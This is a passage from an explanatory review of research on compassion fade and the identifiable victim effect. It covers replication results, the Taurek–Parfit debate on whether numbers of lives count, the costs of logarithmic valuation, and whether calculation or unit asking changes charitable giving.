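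*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019) pooled 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. It found that people said they would help larger groups of victims less, and did help them less. People also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would have less impact, but their empathic concern did not change significantly.

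Lunt (2016) found a similar split in a doctoral dissertation that pooled 144 effects from 40 articles. The identifiability and number of victims affected how much people helped, but not their empathetic attitudes. The two reviews cover much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

This is a problem for the idea that people help less because they feel less for the victims (psychic numbing). Donors could care just as much about a large group but give less to it because they expect less satisfaction or impact from giving.

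### How publication bias inflates an effect

A meta-analysis can only pool the results that researchers report. If journals prefer statistically significant results and researchers don't report the others, the average effect will be too high. This problem, called publication bias, is worst when studies are small.

Suppose the true effect of identifying a victim is a d of 0.10, and many research teams each test it with 30 people per group. With groups that small, a difference is significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.5. About 6% of the teams would get such a result in the expected direction by luck, and they would all overstate the effect at least fivefold. If journals published only those results, the effect would look strong and consistent. The famous experiments by Small and colleagues and by Kogut and Ritov also had about 30 people per group. Researchers would need nearly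 1,600 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10.

Researchers can look for publication bias by plotting each result against the study's precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap among those with weak results suggests that some are missing. Lee and Feeley saw no serious gap in their plot and concluded that publication bias was little cause for concern.

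Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalyzed the same studies in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and came to a different conclusion. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and their corrected estimate of the correlation was .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

The narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is. A single study of 12,802 people, one of the three most powerful in the set, can measure a correlation only to within about .017 either way. Maier and colleagues got a narrower interval because they averaged over several statistical models, and the data favored the ones in which the effect is exactly zero.

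Corrections of this kind can also go too far. They treat larger effects in small studies as a warning sign, but small studies may differ from big ones in other ways. A student who looks at a child's photograph in a quiet laboratory may really respond more strongly than someone who opens a charity's letter at home, and that difference could be wrongly treated as bias. However, the three most powerful studies all found effects of almost zero, even without correction.

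### Rokia again

Maier and colleagues also ran a new, preregistered version of the Rokia experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. The original participants had given more than twice as much for Rokia as for the statistical victims. In the new experiment, identifying the victim explained an estimated 0% of the variation in what people said they would give, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

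That upper limit is equivalent to a d of about 0.11, so the experiment rules out a difference close to the original one, at least for these participants. It does not rule out the d of 0.10 from Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. The donations were also hypothetical, whereas the original participants had real money to give.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, asked whether the two letters in the original experiment were comparable. Rokia's letter showed her photograph, told a story and explained how a donation would help her. The statistical letter listed facts in bullet points, did not explain how donations would help, and described populations that included adults.

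Hart and colleagues wrote two appeals that were identical except that one sought help for a girl named Rokia and the other for "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each appeal came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. The researchers told 1,085 Americans that they could win $50 in a drawing and asked how much they would donate if they won. Donations hardly differed between one girl and many (p = 0.96), and the photograph made no significant difference either.

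An earlier experiment with 924 people gave the same result. Participants read about one poor single mother, five of them, millions of them, or millions with one as an example. The number of mothers did not significantly affect participants' feelings, how much they would donate, whether they would volunteer, or whether they supported government aid.

These experiments test the effect of number better than the original did, because the appeals were so similar. They are a weaker test of identification as charities use it, since a charity that features one child usually also tells a story and shows a face. Hart and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .11, about twice Lee and Feeley's average, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

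The best evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Hart and colleagues report that in a 2014 field experiment, Lesner and Rasmussen mailed real fundraising letters featuring either an identifiable victim or statistics and found no difference in response. This result is compatible with Small and Loewenstein's Habitat for Humanity experiment, which varied only whether the charity had already chosen a family.

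Describing a single victim may even win less support for a public policy than describing the wider problem. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programs more after seeing information about poverty in general than after seeing a story about one poor person. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people supported climate policies more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than about the danger to one.

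### One child or eight again

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, by Rajarshi Majumder and colleagues, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with original materials that Kogut and Ritov supplied. Majumder's team recruited 2,003 Americans online in 2019 and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to help one sick child or eight.

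In the original study, students offered much more for one identified child than for eight, an effect size (d) of about 0.5. In the replication, people offered $2.75 for one identified child and $2.72 for eight, a d of about 0.02. Identification did not significantly change offers for either the single child or the group.

The replication also included versions that described the children as American or Russian. The table gives the average offers.

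| Description of the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, no nationality given | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Unidentified | $2.85 | $2.70 |
| Identified as American | $2.94 | $2.80 |
| Identified as Russian | $2.58 | $2.22 |

The single child received slightly more in every row. Averaged over all the versions, people offered about $2.78 for one child and $2.61 for eight (d ≈ 0.09). The difference was not significant (p = 0.067), and most of it came from the Russian children. The data are consistent with a small preference for a single child, but not with the large one reported in the original study. They also don't support Kogut and Ritov's idea that identification causes the preference, because the unidentified child had the same kind of advantage.

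Majumder and colleagues also list other recent studies with mixed results. In 2022, Hajdi Moche and colleagues found a weak preference for a single victim among Israelis. In Sweden, they found the preference in what people said they would give but not in what they gave. A year later, Moche's team found that three adults received more help than one. Feldman and collaborators found that people donated more when more children were affected. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) ran ten studies in which 9,187 participants judged medical aid projects separately, judged them side by side or had to choose between them. Majumder and colleagues count these results as not supporting the singularity effect.

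Some of these null results come from researchers who helped establish the original findings. Daniel Västfjäll, lead author of the Swedish experiments with one, two and eight children, also coauthored three 2021 studies, with a total of 1,508 participants, in which identifying the victim had no overall effect.

### Refugees in small and large camps

The refugee-camp experiments test psychophysical numbing, not a preference for single victims. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of them with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. One replicated well, but the other produced the opposite effect to the original.

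The replicated result came from the study about sending a plane with water-purification equipment. Ziano and colleagues measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains after setting aside the variation due to other factors. It was 0.55 in the original study and 0.62 and 0.24 in the two replications, all of which are large effects.

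The study that compared aid with roads and jobs originally found a slight preference for the small camp, with a partial eta squared of 0.14. In all three replications, people instead preferred to save 4,500 refugees in the camp of 250,000, with partial eta squared values of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13. Ziano and colleagues call this psychophysical sensitization.

An effect caused by a basic limit on how people perceive numbers should not reverse when researchers change the comparison. Ziano and colleagues suggest that people's politics, their knowledge, the priority they give their own country and the way they evaluate the options may all matter. A comparison with roads and jobs may make people think about which crisis deserves attention, and a camp of 250,000 may look like the more serious crisis. When people judge only the aid, the same large camp may make saving 4,500 lives, or 1,500 a day, look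 like a small achievement.

They did not repeat the grant experiment, so its result still rests on the original study.

### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online database, lists one replication for each of the three best-known papers. It records failures for Small and colleagues and for Kogut and Ritov, and a mixed result for Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. The psychologist Gilad Feldman coauthored all three replications, and their participants answered online. In a signed peer review, he wrote that his team had a few more failed replications in this area. Any weakness in his team's methods could affect all three replications, but Hart's, Moche's and Lesner's teams worked separately and also found little or no effect.

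A defender of the original findings could argue that hypothetical money hides the effect, because people can be generous without spending anything. The replication with eight children also capped offers at $5, while the original question had no upper limit. About 36% of those who read about identified American children offered the full $5, so they could not show a stronger response.

But the evidence does not suggest that real money would restore the effect. Lee and Feeley found no significant difference in the effect between studies of real and hypothetical giving. In the Swedish experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues, the advantage of one child over two was much larger with hypothetical money (d ≈ 0.86) than with real money (d ≈ 0.26). Lesner and Rasmussen's letters asked for real donations.

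A better objection is that the victims may not have been presented vividly enough. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the children's photographs to make them harder to recognize, and Lunt found that the effect on helping was stronger when the appeal described the victim vividly. Yet a clear photograph did not help in Hart's experiment. If the effect depends on a particular set of pictures, it tells us little about how people respond to victims in general.

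Online participants may be more distracted than students in a laboratory, but in two of the studies they did respond to other details. After Hart and colleagues removed 230 people from their first experiment for failing attention checks, the rest supported aid to American mothers far more than aid to Kenyan ones. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, people offered less for Russian children than for American ones. Participants who noticed a child's nationality presumably also noticed whether there was one child or eight.

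Finally, people may have changed. Hart and colleagues note that the early research encouraged charities to build their appeals around individual stories. Donors who have seen hundreds of these appeals may no longer respond to them. Majumder and colleagues doubt that time explains their result, because other findings from the 1980s and 1990s have replicated in similar samples. But those findings concerned overconfidence and money, and charities had not spent years using them in appeals to the public.

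None of the three large experiments on identified victims repeated the original procedure of handing people cash and then asking for some of it. A team could test for an effect of d = 0.10 by giving $5 each to about 3,100 people, which would cost roughly $16,000 plus recruitment.

### What remains of each finding

The table compares the original results with the best current estimates. The last column shows how much confidence the evidence justifies in each finding as a general pattern.

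| Finding | Original effect | Best current estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims | $2.83 against $1.17 | d of about 0.10, or about zero after correction for publication bias | Low |
| People give more to one identified child than to eight | d of about 0.5 (hypothetical money) and 0.9 (real money) | d between 0 and 0.1 (hypothetical money) | Low |
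| Giving already falls from one child to two | d of about 0.86 (hypothetical) and 0.26 (real) | Uncertain, and probably smaller than the original | Low |
| Empathy weakens as victims are added | More distress for one identified child than for eight | No significant change in empathic concern | Low |
| Aid that saves a fixed number of people seems less beneficial in a larger camp | Partial eta squared of 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.62 | Fairly high |
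| The same preference appears when people compare the aid with projects at home | Partial eta squared of 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 in the opposite direction | Very low |
| Help does not rise in proportion to the number of victims | Eight identified children received less than one | Eight received about the same as one | High |

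## When is a response that does not grow with the numbers a mistake?

A response that stays the same however many lives are at stake is a mistake when someone uses it to choose between saving more people and saving fewer, but not necessarily when it only reflects what a person feels or can afford. A response that rises by less with each additional life is harder to judge, because it leads to the right decision in simple choices and very bad decisions in some others.

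### The case for counting every life equally

Slovic's straight-line benchmark rests on the premise that every life has equal value. It also requires a second premise: that the value of saving someone does not depend on how many other people are in danger or have already escaped it. If each person adds the same value v, then

V(N) = v + v + ... + v = N × v

Anyone who rejects the second premise has to explain why the value of saving a person should depend on how many others were saved first. Suppose a lifeboat crew pulls ten people from the water one at a time. If the value of the rescue is the base-10 logarithm of the number saved, the second person adds 0.30 and the tenth adds less than 0.05. But the tenth person had as much to lose as the second, and the crew could have rescued them in the opposite order.

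Economists usually assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, point out that applying this assumption to lifesaving implies less concern for each individual as the number at risk grows. The assumption makes sense for meals, because a person is less hungry at the tenth than at the first, but it makes less sense for rescues, because each one benefits a different person.

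### Budgets, birds and feelings

Valuing each life equally does not mean that payments should rise in proportion to the number saved, because household budgets are limited. Each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number, so no single answer was wrong in itself. But a limited budget does not justify ignoring the number when deciding how to spend a fixed sum. A donor with $80 who could protect either 2,000 or 200,000 birds would pay the same amount either way.

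Additional birds or lakes may be worth less than the first ones, but a person's life doesn't become less valuable to that person because many other people are alive.

Another defense is that how strongly people feel about a loss need not reflect how bad they judge it to be. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a nuclear war that killed a hundred million people. He was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". Nobody could function with that much grief, and his inability to feel it does not mean he thought the war would be no worse than one man's suffering.

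People make a mistake when they use the strength of a feeling to decide how much to do. Slovic argues that they often do this, because information that evokes no feeling has little influence on their decisions. It is therefore not an error for people in an experiment to report the same sympathy however many lives are at stake, but it may be one to spend a health budget as if the number made no difference.

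### Should the numbers count at all?

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek rejects adding up people's losses. He imagines having a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would say he should save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

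Taurek's main reason is that nobody suffers the total loss. If five people die, each of them loses one life, and none of them loses more than David would. Similarly, he argues, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. In a fire, though, he would save five objects rather than one if each had the same value, because the five together are worth five times as much to him. With people, he cares about what each person loses, not that person's value to anyone else.

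Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging the five. He thinks a third party may take David's side in the same way, so nobody has a duty to save the five.

Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that David may prioritize his own life because it is his own. That permission does not extend to a stranger who would lose nothing by saving the five.

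Parfit agrees that fifty headaches are not the same thing as a migraine, but says that together they could be as bad. Someone who had all fifty could sensibly say that they had suffered more than they would have from one migraine. Parfit sees no reason why the comparison should stop making sense when fifty people have one headache each. If a sum of suffering has to be felt by one person, he asks, why not also require that the person feel it all at one time, which would make a day of pain no worse than a moment of it?

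Taurek thinks tossing a coin best expresses equal concern for each person. Parfit answers that people who save the larger group also give everyone equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He accepts that there is some reason to give people equal chances, but thinks saving five lives instead of one outweighs it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a coin toss might still be right when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) argues that the numbers are always relevant but may only sometimes be decisive.

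Parfit's reply may not persuade someone who denies that deaths add up. *Save the Five* therefore starts from a different premise: rescuers ought to raise a person's odds of surviving whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. Suppose the roll of a die has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, and the rescuers have one ship and do not know who is where. Sending the ship to the big island gives each person a 5/6 chance of survival, and sending it to the small island gives each a 1/6 chance.

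Suppose the rescuers could make this choice separately for each person. The premise implies that they should choose the 5/6 chance every time. Together, those six choices have the same result as sending the ship to the big island, so the rescuers reach the decision to save the five without adding up lives.

A follower of Taurek could object that in the drug case the rescuer knows who will die. *Save the Five* asks which piece of knowledge makes the difference. It would be strange if rescuers lost their duty to save the five by learning only that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order. A name or a photograph seems hardly more important. Detailed knowledge of the six people's lives might matter, but rescuers, charities and health ministries rarely have it.

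Even if Taurek is right, his view gives little support to valuing lifesaving programs the same regardless of how many people they save. He would flip a coin when helping some people means abandoning others. But if one program saves 1,000 people, and another saves the same 1,000 plus 9,000 more at the same cost, choosing the larger program takes nothing from anyone.

Taurek also accepts that the owners of a shared rescue ship might agree in advance to save the greatest number. If none of them knows where they will be in a disaster, that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. A public health budget is often similar. But Taurek thinks people who already know they will be in the smaller group, such as the few residents of the remote end of an island, could fairly refuse to pay an equal share for a ship that will always go to the other end first. In a similar case, Parfit would have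 the larger group pay the smaller group's share rather than flip a coin between them.

### What people choose when they see both options

Another argument for counting lives relies on people's own judgment. Most Israeli students favored seven children over one when they had to choose, and most Oregon students ranked treatments by the number of lives saved when they saw them side by side. If people reject a response that does not grow with the numbers once they can compare the options, that response is a mistake by their own standards, whatever moral theory is correct.

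Shopping experiments support this argument, because there is less doubt about what buyers want. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describe one in which people who saw only one of two servings of ice cream would pay more for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled one, while people who saw both would pay more for the 8 ounces. In another experiment, people offered more for 24 intact dishes than for a set with 31 intact dishes and 9 broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time.

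Hsee and colleagues explain both results by how easy each feature is to judge. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup is not full. When people judge a serving on its own, the amount therefore has little effect, even though they want more ice cream. The number of lives a program saves could have little effect for the same reason.

Comparison can also mislead. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither judging options separately nor comparing them is reliable, because comparison can give too much weight to a feature that hardly affects people's experience. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, found that people who compare options can misjudge how happy each will make them. A buyer may pay extra for a slightly sharper television because the difference is obvious in the shop, then never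 notice it at home.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* page, part of an online database of replications, records a mixed outcome. People who considered the scenarios together did overestimate how much happiness depended on differences in quantity, such as selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80. This could be a problem for the argument from reflection, since the number of lives saved is also a quantity.

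But these experiments judge a choice by how happy it later makes the person who chose. That standard works for televisions, which people watch one at a time, but it is wrong for a rescue because the benefit goes to the people rescued. Seven children gain as much from treatment whether or not the donor also considered a program for one child. If comparing the two programs makes the donor notice the other six children, it corrects an oversight.

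Comparing options might also change answers by hinting that the researcher expects people to follow the numbers. A better test would make the number easier to judge without showing a second option. For instance, researchers could tell two separate groups that a typical program saves 500 people, then ask one group about a program that saves 1,000 and the other about a program that saves 10,000. If the groups' answers now differed, the original flat response probably came from missing context. Hsee and colleagues report that they could create or remove reversals between separate and joint evaluation by changing how easy a feature was to judge.

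The argument from reflection shows that more lives should count for more, but not how much more. When students could give to both one child and a group of seven, they split their money almost evenly. To decide whether a response that rises only slowly with the numbers is also a mistake, we have to look at the choices it leads to.

### What a compressed scale costs

Suppose the value of saving N lives is

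V(N) = log10(N)

and saving nobody has a value of 0. Saving a million lives is then worth 6, and saving a billion is worth 9.

Someone who values saving lives by the base-10 logarithm of the number saved will choose to save a million people for certain over a 50% chance of saving a billion. The certain option is worth 6 on this scale, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, the same as saving about 32,000 people for certain. Yet the gamble saves 500 million people on average, 500 times as many as the certain option. The chance of saving the billion would have to rise to two-thirds before this person valued the two options equally.

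The scale also distorts spending. If a government spends in proportion to value, it will spend only 1.5 times as much to save a billion people as to save a million. If it would pay up to $6 billion to save the million, or $6,000 per life, it would pay up to $9 billion to save the billion, or $9 per life.

Finally, if the value of a rescue is the base-10 logarithm of the number of lives saved, the total depends on how people divide the rescue into programs. Saving 1,000 people is worth 3, so a thousand such programs judged one by one are worth 3,000. A single program that saves the same million people is worth 6. An official could therefore make the work look 500 times as valuable by splitting it up, without saving any more people.

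One could avoid this by applying the logarithm to the total number saved by all the programs, but that would recreate the lifeboat problem on a larger scale. The first program would be worth 3 and the thousandth only about 0.0004, although each saves 1,000 people.

The table compares this scale with four others. The power law uses the exponent of 0.32 from the experiment on war deaths. The falling scale, V(N) = N^−0.1, is only an illustration. Its value drops by about a fifth each time the number of lives rises tenfold.

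| Scale | A million lives for certain | A 50% chance of a billion | Spending on a billion lives compared with a million | Value of a thousand programs that save 1,000 each compared with one that saves a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 1,000 times | Equal |
| Power law, exponent 0.32 | 83 | 379 | 9.1 times | 110 times |
| Logarithmic | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 times | 500 times |
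| Flat | 1 | 0.5 | Equal | 1,000 times |
| Falling | 0.25 | 0.06 | Half | 2,000 times |

Mild compression does not always cause the same errors. Someone who follows the power law would take the gamble even if the chance of success were only 12%. But they would still spend far too little on the larger program and value the same rescue more highly when it is split into parts.

Any rising scale, however slowly it rises, leads to the right choice between two programs with certain results and the same cost, because a person who uses it will choose the one that saves more lives. A person with a flat scale would not care whether a program saved a million people or a billion, and a person with a falling scale would rather save the million.

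A very small difference in value may not be enough to decide between two programs. On the logarithmic scale, saving 1.1 million people instead of 1 million adds only 0.04, the same as saving 11 people instead of 10. A minor advantage of the smaller program, such as being easier to explain to voters, could then outweigh saving another 100,000 lives.

### Compression or caution?

Choosing the certain million over the gamble is not necessarily a mistake. Someone could value every life equally and still refuse a 50% chance of saving nobody, since maximizing the average number of lives saved is not the only reasonable way to deal with risk. We cannot tell from this one choice whether a person is being cautious or has lost track of the difference between a million and a billion.

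Removing the risk would help to distinguish a cautious person from someone who values lives on a logarithmic scale. The cautious person should still value saving a billion people for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million for certain, and should have no preference between one large program and a thousand small ones that save the same people. Someone who uses the logarithmic scale would answer both questions differently.

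Another test is to repeat the gamble many times. Suppose a person must choose a thousand times between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 100,000. On the logarithmic scale the certain option is worth 3 and the gamble 2.5, so a person who judges each choice separately will take the certain option every time and save a million people. If the gambles are independent, taking all of them would save about 50 million people, and almost certainly more than 45 million, so someone who is cautious about the total would take the gambles.

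The clearest test is to ask about deaths instead of lives saved. If the badness of a disaster is the base-10 logarithm of its death toll, a million certain deaths have a badness of 6, and a 50% chance of a billion deaths has an expected badness of 4.5. Someone who judges deaths this way would risk a billion deaths to avoid a certain million, which is the opposite of caution. A person who prefers saving a million lives for certain to a 50% chance of saving a billion, but takes the gamble when the same numbers are deaths, is probably compressing the numbers.

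## Does calculation correct people's judgments?

Calculation can make people's judgments more consistent, but it does not reliably lead them to give more or help more people. In the best-known experiments, it closed the gap between donations to one child and donations to millions of anonymous victims only by reducing donations to the child. Asking people to choose between two causes directs more money to the larger group than encouraging them to calculate does.

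"Correcting" a judgment can mean three different things. Suppose the same sum would treat either one sick child or eight, and a donor gives $10 to the one and $5 to the eight. Cutting the first gift to $5 makes the gifts more consistent but gives the children less. Raising the second gift to $15 increases total giving. Swapping the two amounts keeps the total at $15 but allocates it better. As Small and colleagues point out, nobody knows the correct amount to give to a person in need, so we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the first gift is too large or the second too small.

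### Teaching donors about the effect

In their Study 1, half of the participants read a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect before the letter asking for a donation. As an example, the lesson contrasted the donations for Baby Jessica with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who die in car accidents.

In Study 4, 165 other participants did one of two exercises before reading the letter. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The others described their feelings about prompts such as the word "baby". The table gives the average donations, out of a possible $5.

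| Before the request | Rokia | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1, lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 4, questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Study 4, arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

In Study 1, the lesson cut the gap between donations to identified and statistical victims from $1.66 to $0.10, but donations to statistical victims barely rose. The average donation across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

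Participants might have given Rokia less because they thought the researchers disapproved of favoring her. Study 2 tested one version of this explanation with 99 new participants. Some read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and others read that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average donations in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43. But participants could have inferred from either wording that favoring Rokia was a bias.

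Study 4 avoids this problem because neither exercise mentioned victims. But every participant did one of the two exercises, so the study alone cannot show whether arithmetic lowered donations to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them. Untreated participants in Studies 1 and 3 gave her at least as much as the Study 4 participants who had thought about feelings, so arithmetic probably lowered donations.

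These results are tentative, because each group had only about 30 to 40 people and later large experiments mostly failed to find that people favor a single victim. The arithmetic also had nothing to do with saving lives. The statistical letter gave the number of hungry people, but not how many a $5 donation would feed. The experiments therefore tested whether an analytical frame of mind changes giving, not whether people give more after working out how much good they could do.

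Thinking carefully can also make people more generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidized drugs. When a second task distracted the participants, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients whom they blamed for their illness than to help other patients. Without the distraction, liberals helped both groups of patients equally.

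### Valuing by feeling and by calculation

The exercises in Study 4 came from *Music, pandas, and muggers* by Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004). They argued that people who rely on feeling notice whether there is something to value but largely ignore how much there is, while people who calculate respond more steadily to the amount. In one experiment, they asked what people would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. The number of CDs made less difference to people who had just answered questions about feelings than to those who had just solved numerical problems.

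In the simplest version of this theory, people who rely on feeling place the same value, A, on helping any number of children, while people who rely on calculation place a value of k × N on helping N children. If A is $20 and k is $4, the first group values helping either one child or 20 children at $20, while the second values helping one child at $4 and 20 children at $80. Calculation should therefore lower gifts to one child and raise gifts to a large group.

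Small and colleagues found that prompting people to calculate reduced donations to an identified victim but did not increase donations to statistical victims. The increase may have been missing because the letter didn't tell donors what their money would achieve for each person. Without that information, people who calculate may have less reason to trust their sympathy and no other basis for deciding how much to give.

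Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) argue in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* that intuitive judgment takes quantity into account by ranking options from smallest to largest, but that people need calculation to judge how far apart the options are. Earlier experiments could not detect this ranking because each participant usually saw only one of two amounts.

In one experiment, 538 people said what they would pay for each of three pizzas. The smallest measured 10 inches and the largest 18, while the middle one measured 12, 14 or 16 inches, depending on the group. A 16-inch pizza is 75% of the way from the smallest to the largest in diameter, but the average offer for it was only 59% of the way from the lowest price to the highest. A 12-inch pizza is 25% of the way in diameter, and the offer for it was 37% of the way in price. Labeling the pizzas "small", "medium" and "large", or numbering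 them, moved the offers closer to halfway, to 52% for the 16-inch pizza and 41% for the 12-inch one.

With the 16-inch pizza in the middle, each of the last two inches added about twice as much to the offers as each of the first six, which is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. If people judge lifesaving programs the same way, seeing several at once will help them rank the programs but may not help them judge how much more one saves than another. Someone who only ranks programs that save a thousand, a million and a billion people would value the middle one halfway between the others, much as many people in David Landy's experiment misplaced a million on the number line.

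### Making a number easier to judge

Calculation is of little use to people who cannot tell whether a number is large. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, showed that people who barely respond to differences in a number can become much more sensitive to them when given a little context. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one score from an unfamiliar exam, and the researchers varied what they told the student about the exam.

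| What students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students without context rated the worst and best scores nearly the same. Those who knew the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it, and those who knew the range distinguished all four scores.

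Knowing the usual range of an attribute can also help people judge it, as seeing a second option does. In another of Hsee's experiments, students priced one or both of two CD players. One held more discs, and the other had less sound distortion. Students who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while those who saw both preferred the one with better sound. When the researchers explained the usual range of distortion, students who saw only one player also favored the one with better sound.

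If donors know only that the average program saves 500 people, programs that save 1,000 and 10,000 may both simply seem good. Knowing the range across programs would make the difference clearer, but only if the range is narrow enough. Hsee and colleagues note that people see less difference between two values when the possible range is wider. If the range ran from zero to a billion lives, 1,000 and 10,000 would be almost indistinguishable.

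### Comparing two causes

Real comparisons between causes can change both how much people give and which causes they give to. Kogut and Ritov showed students side-by-side appeals for one sick child and a group of seven. Some students could divide their money between the appeals, while others had to choose one. The single child was not in the group photograph, so favoring that child did not mean giving less to save the same child and seven others.

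The table gives average donations in shekels.

| What students saw | To the one child | To the seven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one child | 9.50 | – | 9.50 |
| Only the seven | – | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Both, free to divide their money | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both, able to help only one side | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

Of the 37 students who were free to divide their money and gave any of it, 20 gave the same amount to the single child as to the group of seven. An equal split may feel fair, but it gives each child in the group a seventh as much as the single child. The students who had to choose one side could not avoid the comparison by splitting their money.

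Whether showing donors both cases lowers giving depends on what the charity showed them before. If it had shown everyone the single child, it would raise less by showing both. If it had shown half its donors the single child and the other half the group of seven, it would have raised 7.55 shekels per donor at these averages, including 2.80 for the group. Making donors choose between the cases would raise about the same total but almost double the amount for the group, to 5.29 shekels per donor.

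Comparison does not always draw attention to the number of lives. Kogut and Ritov cite an experiment in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers, but reversed their preference when they judged the two together. They may have decided that humans matter more than dolphins. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, found that seeing two appeals together made helping the cause people ranked as more important seem more beneficial and less costly, regardless of the actual costs. Comparison can therefore strengthen a preference for the wrong program if people have misjudged which one matters more.

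### Asking about one person first

Unit asking uses people's insensitivity to numbers to increase their donations. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Unit Asking*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. The fundraiser describes a group in need, such as 20 kindergarten pupils from poor families whose principal wants to buy them Christmas gifts.
2. The fundraiser asks how much the donor would hypothetically give to help one of the pupils.
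3. The fundraiser asks how much the donor will give to help all 20.

In the original experiment, people who considered only one pupil offered about $15, and people who considered all 20 offered about $18. Someone who has just said $15 for one pupil would find it inconsistent to offer only $18 for 20, so they offer more. The method works because the first answer is so high. If a donor willing to give $18 to the whole class thought in proportion to the number of pupils, they would say 90 cents for one pupil and then have no reason to raise the second offer.

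The researchers also used unit asking in real fundraisers. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, they asked 101 wealthy business students to support the research of 70 doctoral students. Unit asking increased donations by more than 500%. The researchers suggested the effect may be stronger among wealthy donors because their budgets are more flexible. With so few donors, though, a handful of very large gifts could account for much of the increase.

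The basic finding has replicated, with smaller effects. Simmons's *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (2013) repeated the experiment about Christmas gifts twice. The original effect size was d = 0.88. Simmons found 0.24 with materials he wrote himself, just short of significance, and 0.48 with the original materials and more participants. In his studies, people who considered only one pupil also offered less than people who considered only the group of 20. This lower starting point may have weakened the effect. A later large replication found that unit asking increased donations for children, animals and the environment.

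But increasing donations does not necessarily make them more sensitive to the number of people helped. Other researchers tested unit asking with groups of different sizes in four donation studies. The method produced a one-time increase in offers, but they found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups. Asking about a series of gradually larger groups raised offers further in three of the four studies, but again did not make them depend on the size of the final group. If these results are right, a charity that helps 20 people and one that helps 2,000 could both raise more money by asking about one person first, but the larger charity would raise little or no more than the smaller one.

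### Which treatments improve which outcome?

The table separates the three kinds of correction.

| Treatment | Consistency | Total giving | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about identifiable victims | Better | Lower | No gain for statistical victims |
| Arithmetic before giving | Better | Probably lower | No gain for statistical victims |
| Showing two causes, with free division | Better | Lower than for the single child alone | Roughly equal split |
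| Making donors choose between two causes | Better | About the average of two separate appeals | Most money goes to the larger group |
| Giving a range for an unfamiliar number | Better, for exam scores and CD players | Not tested | Not tested |
| Asking about one person first | Better between one person and the group | Higher | No evidence that larger groups gain more |

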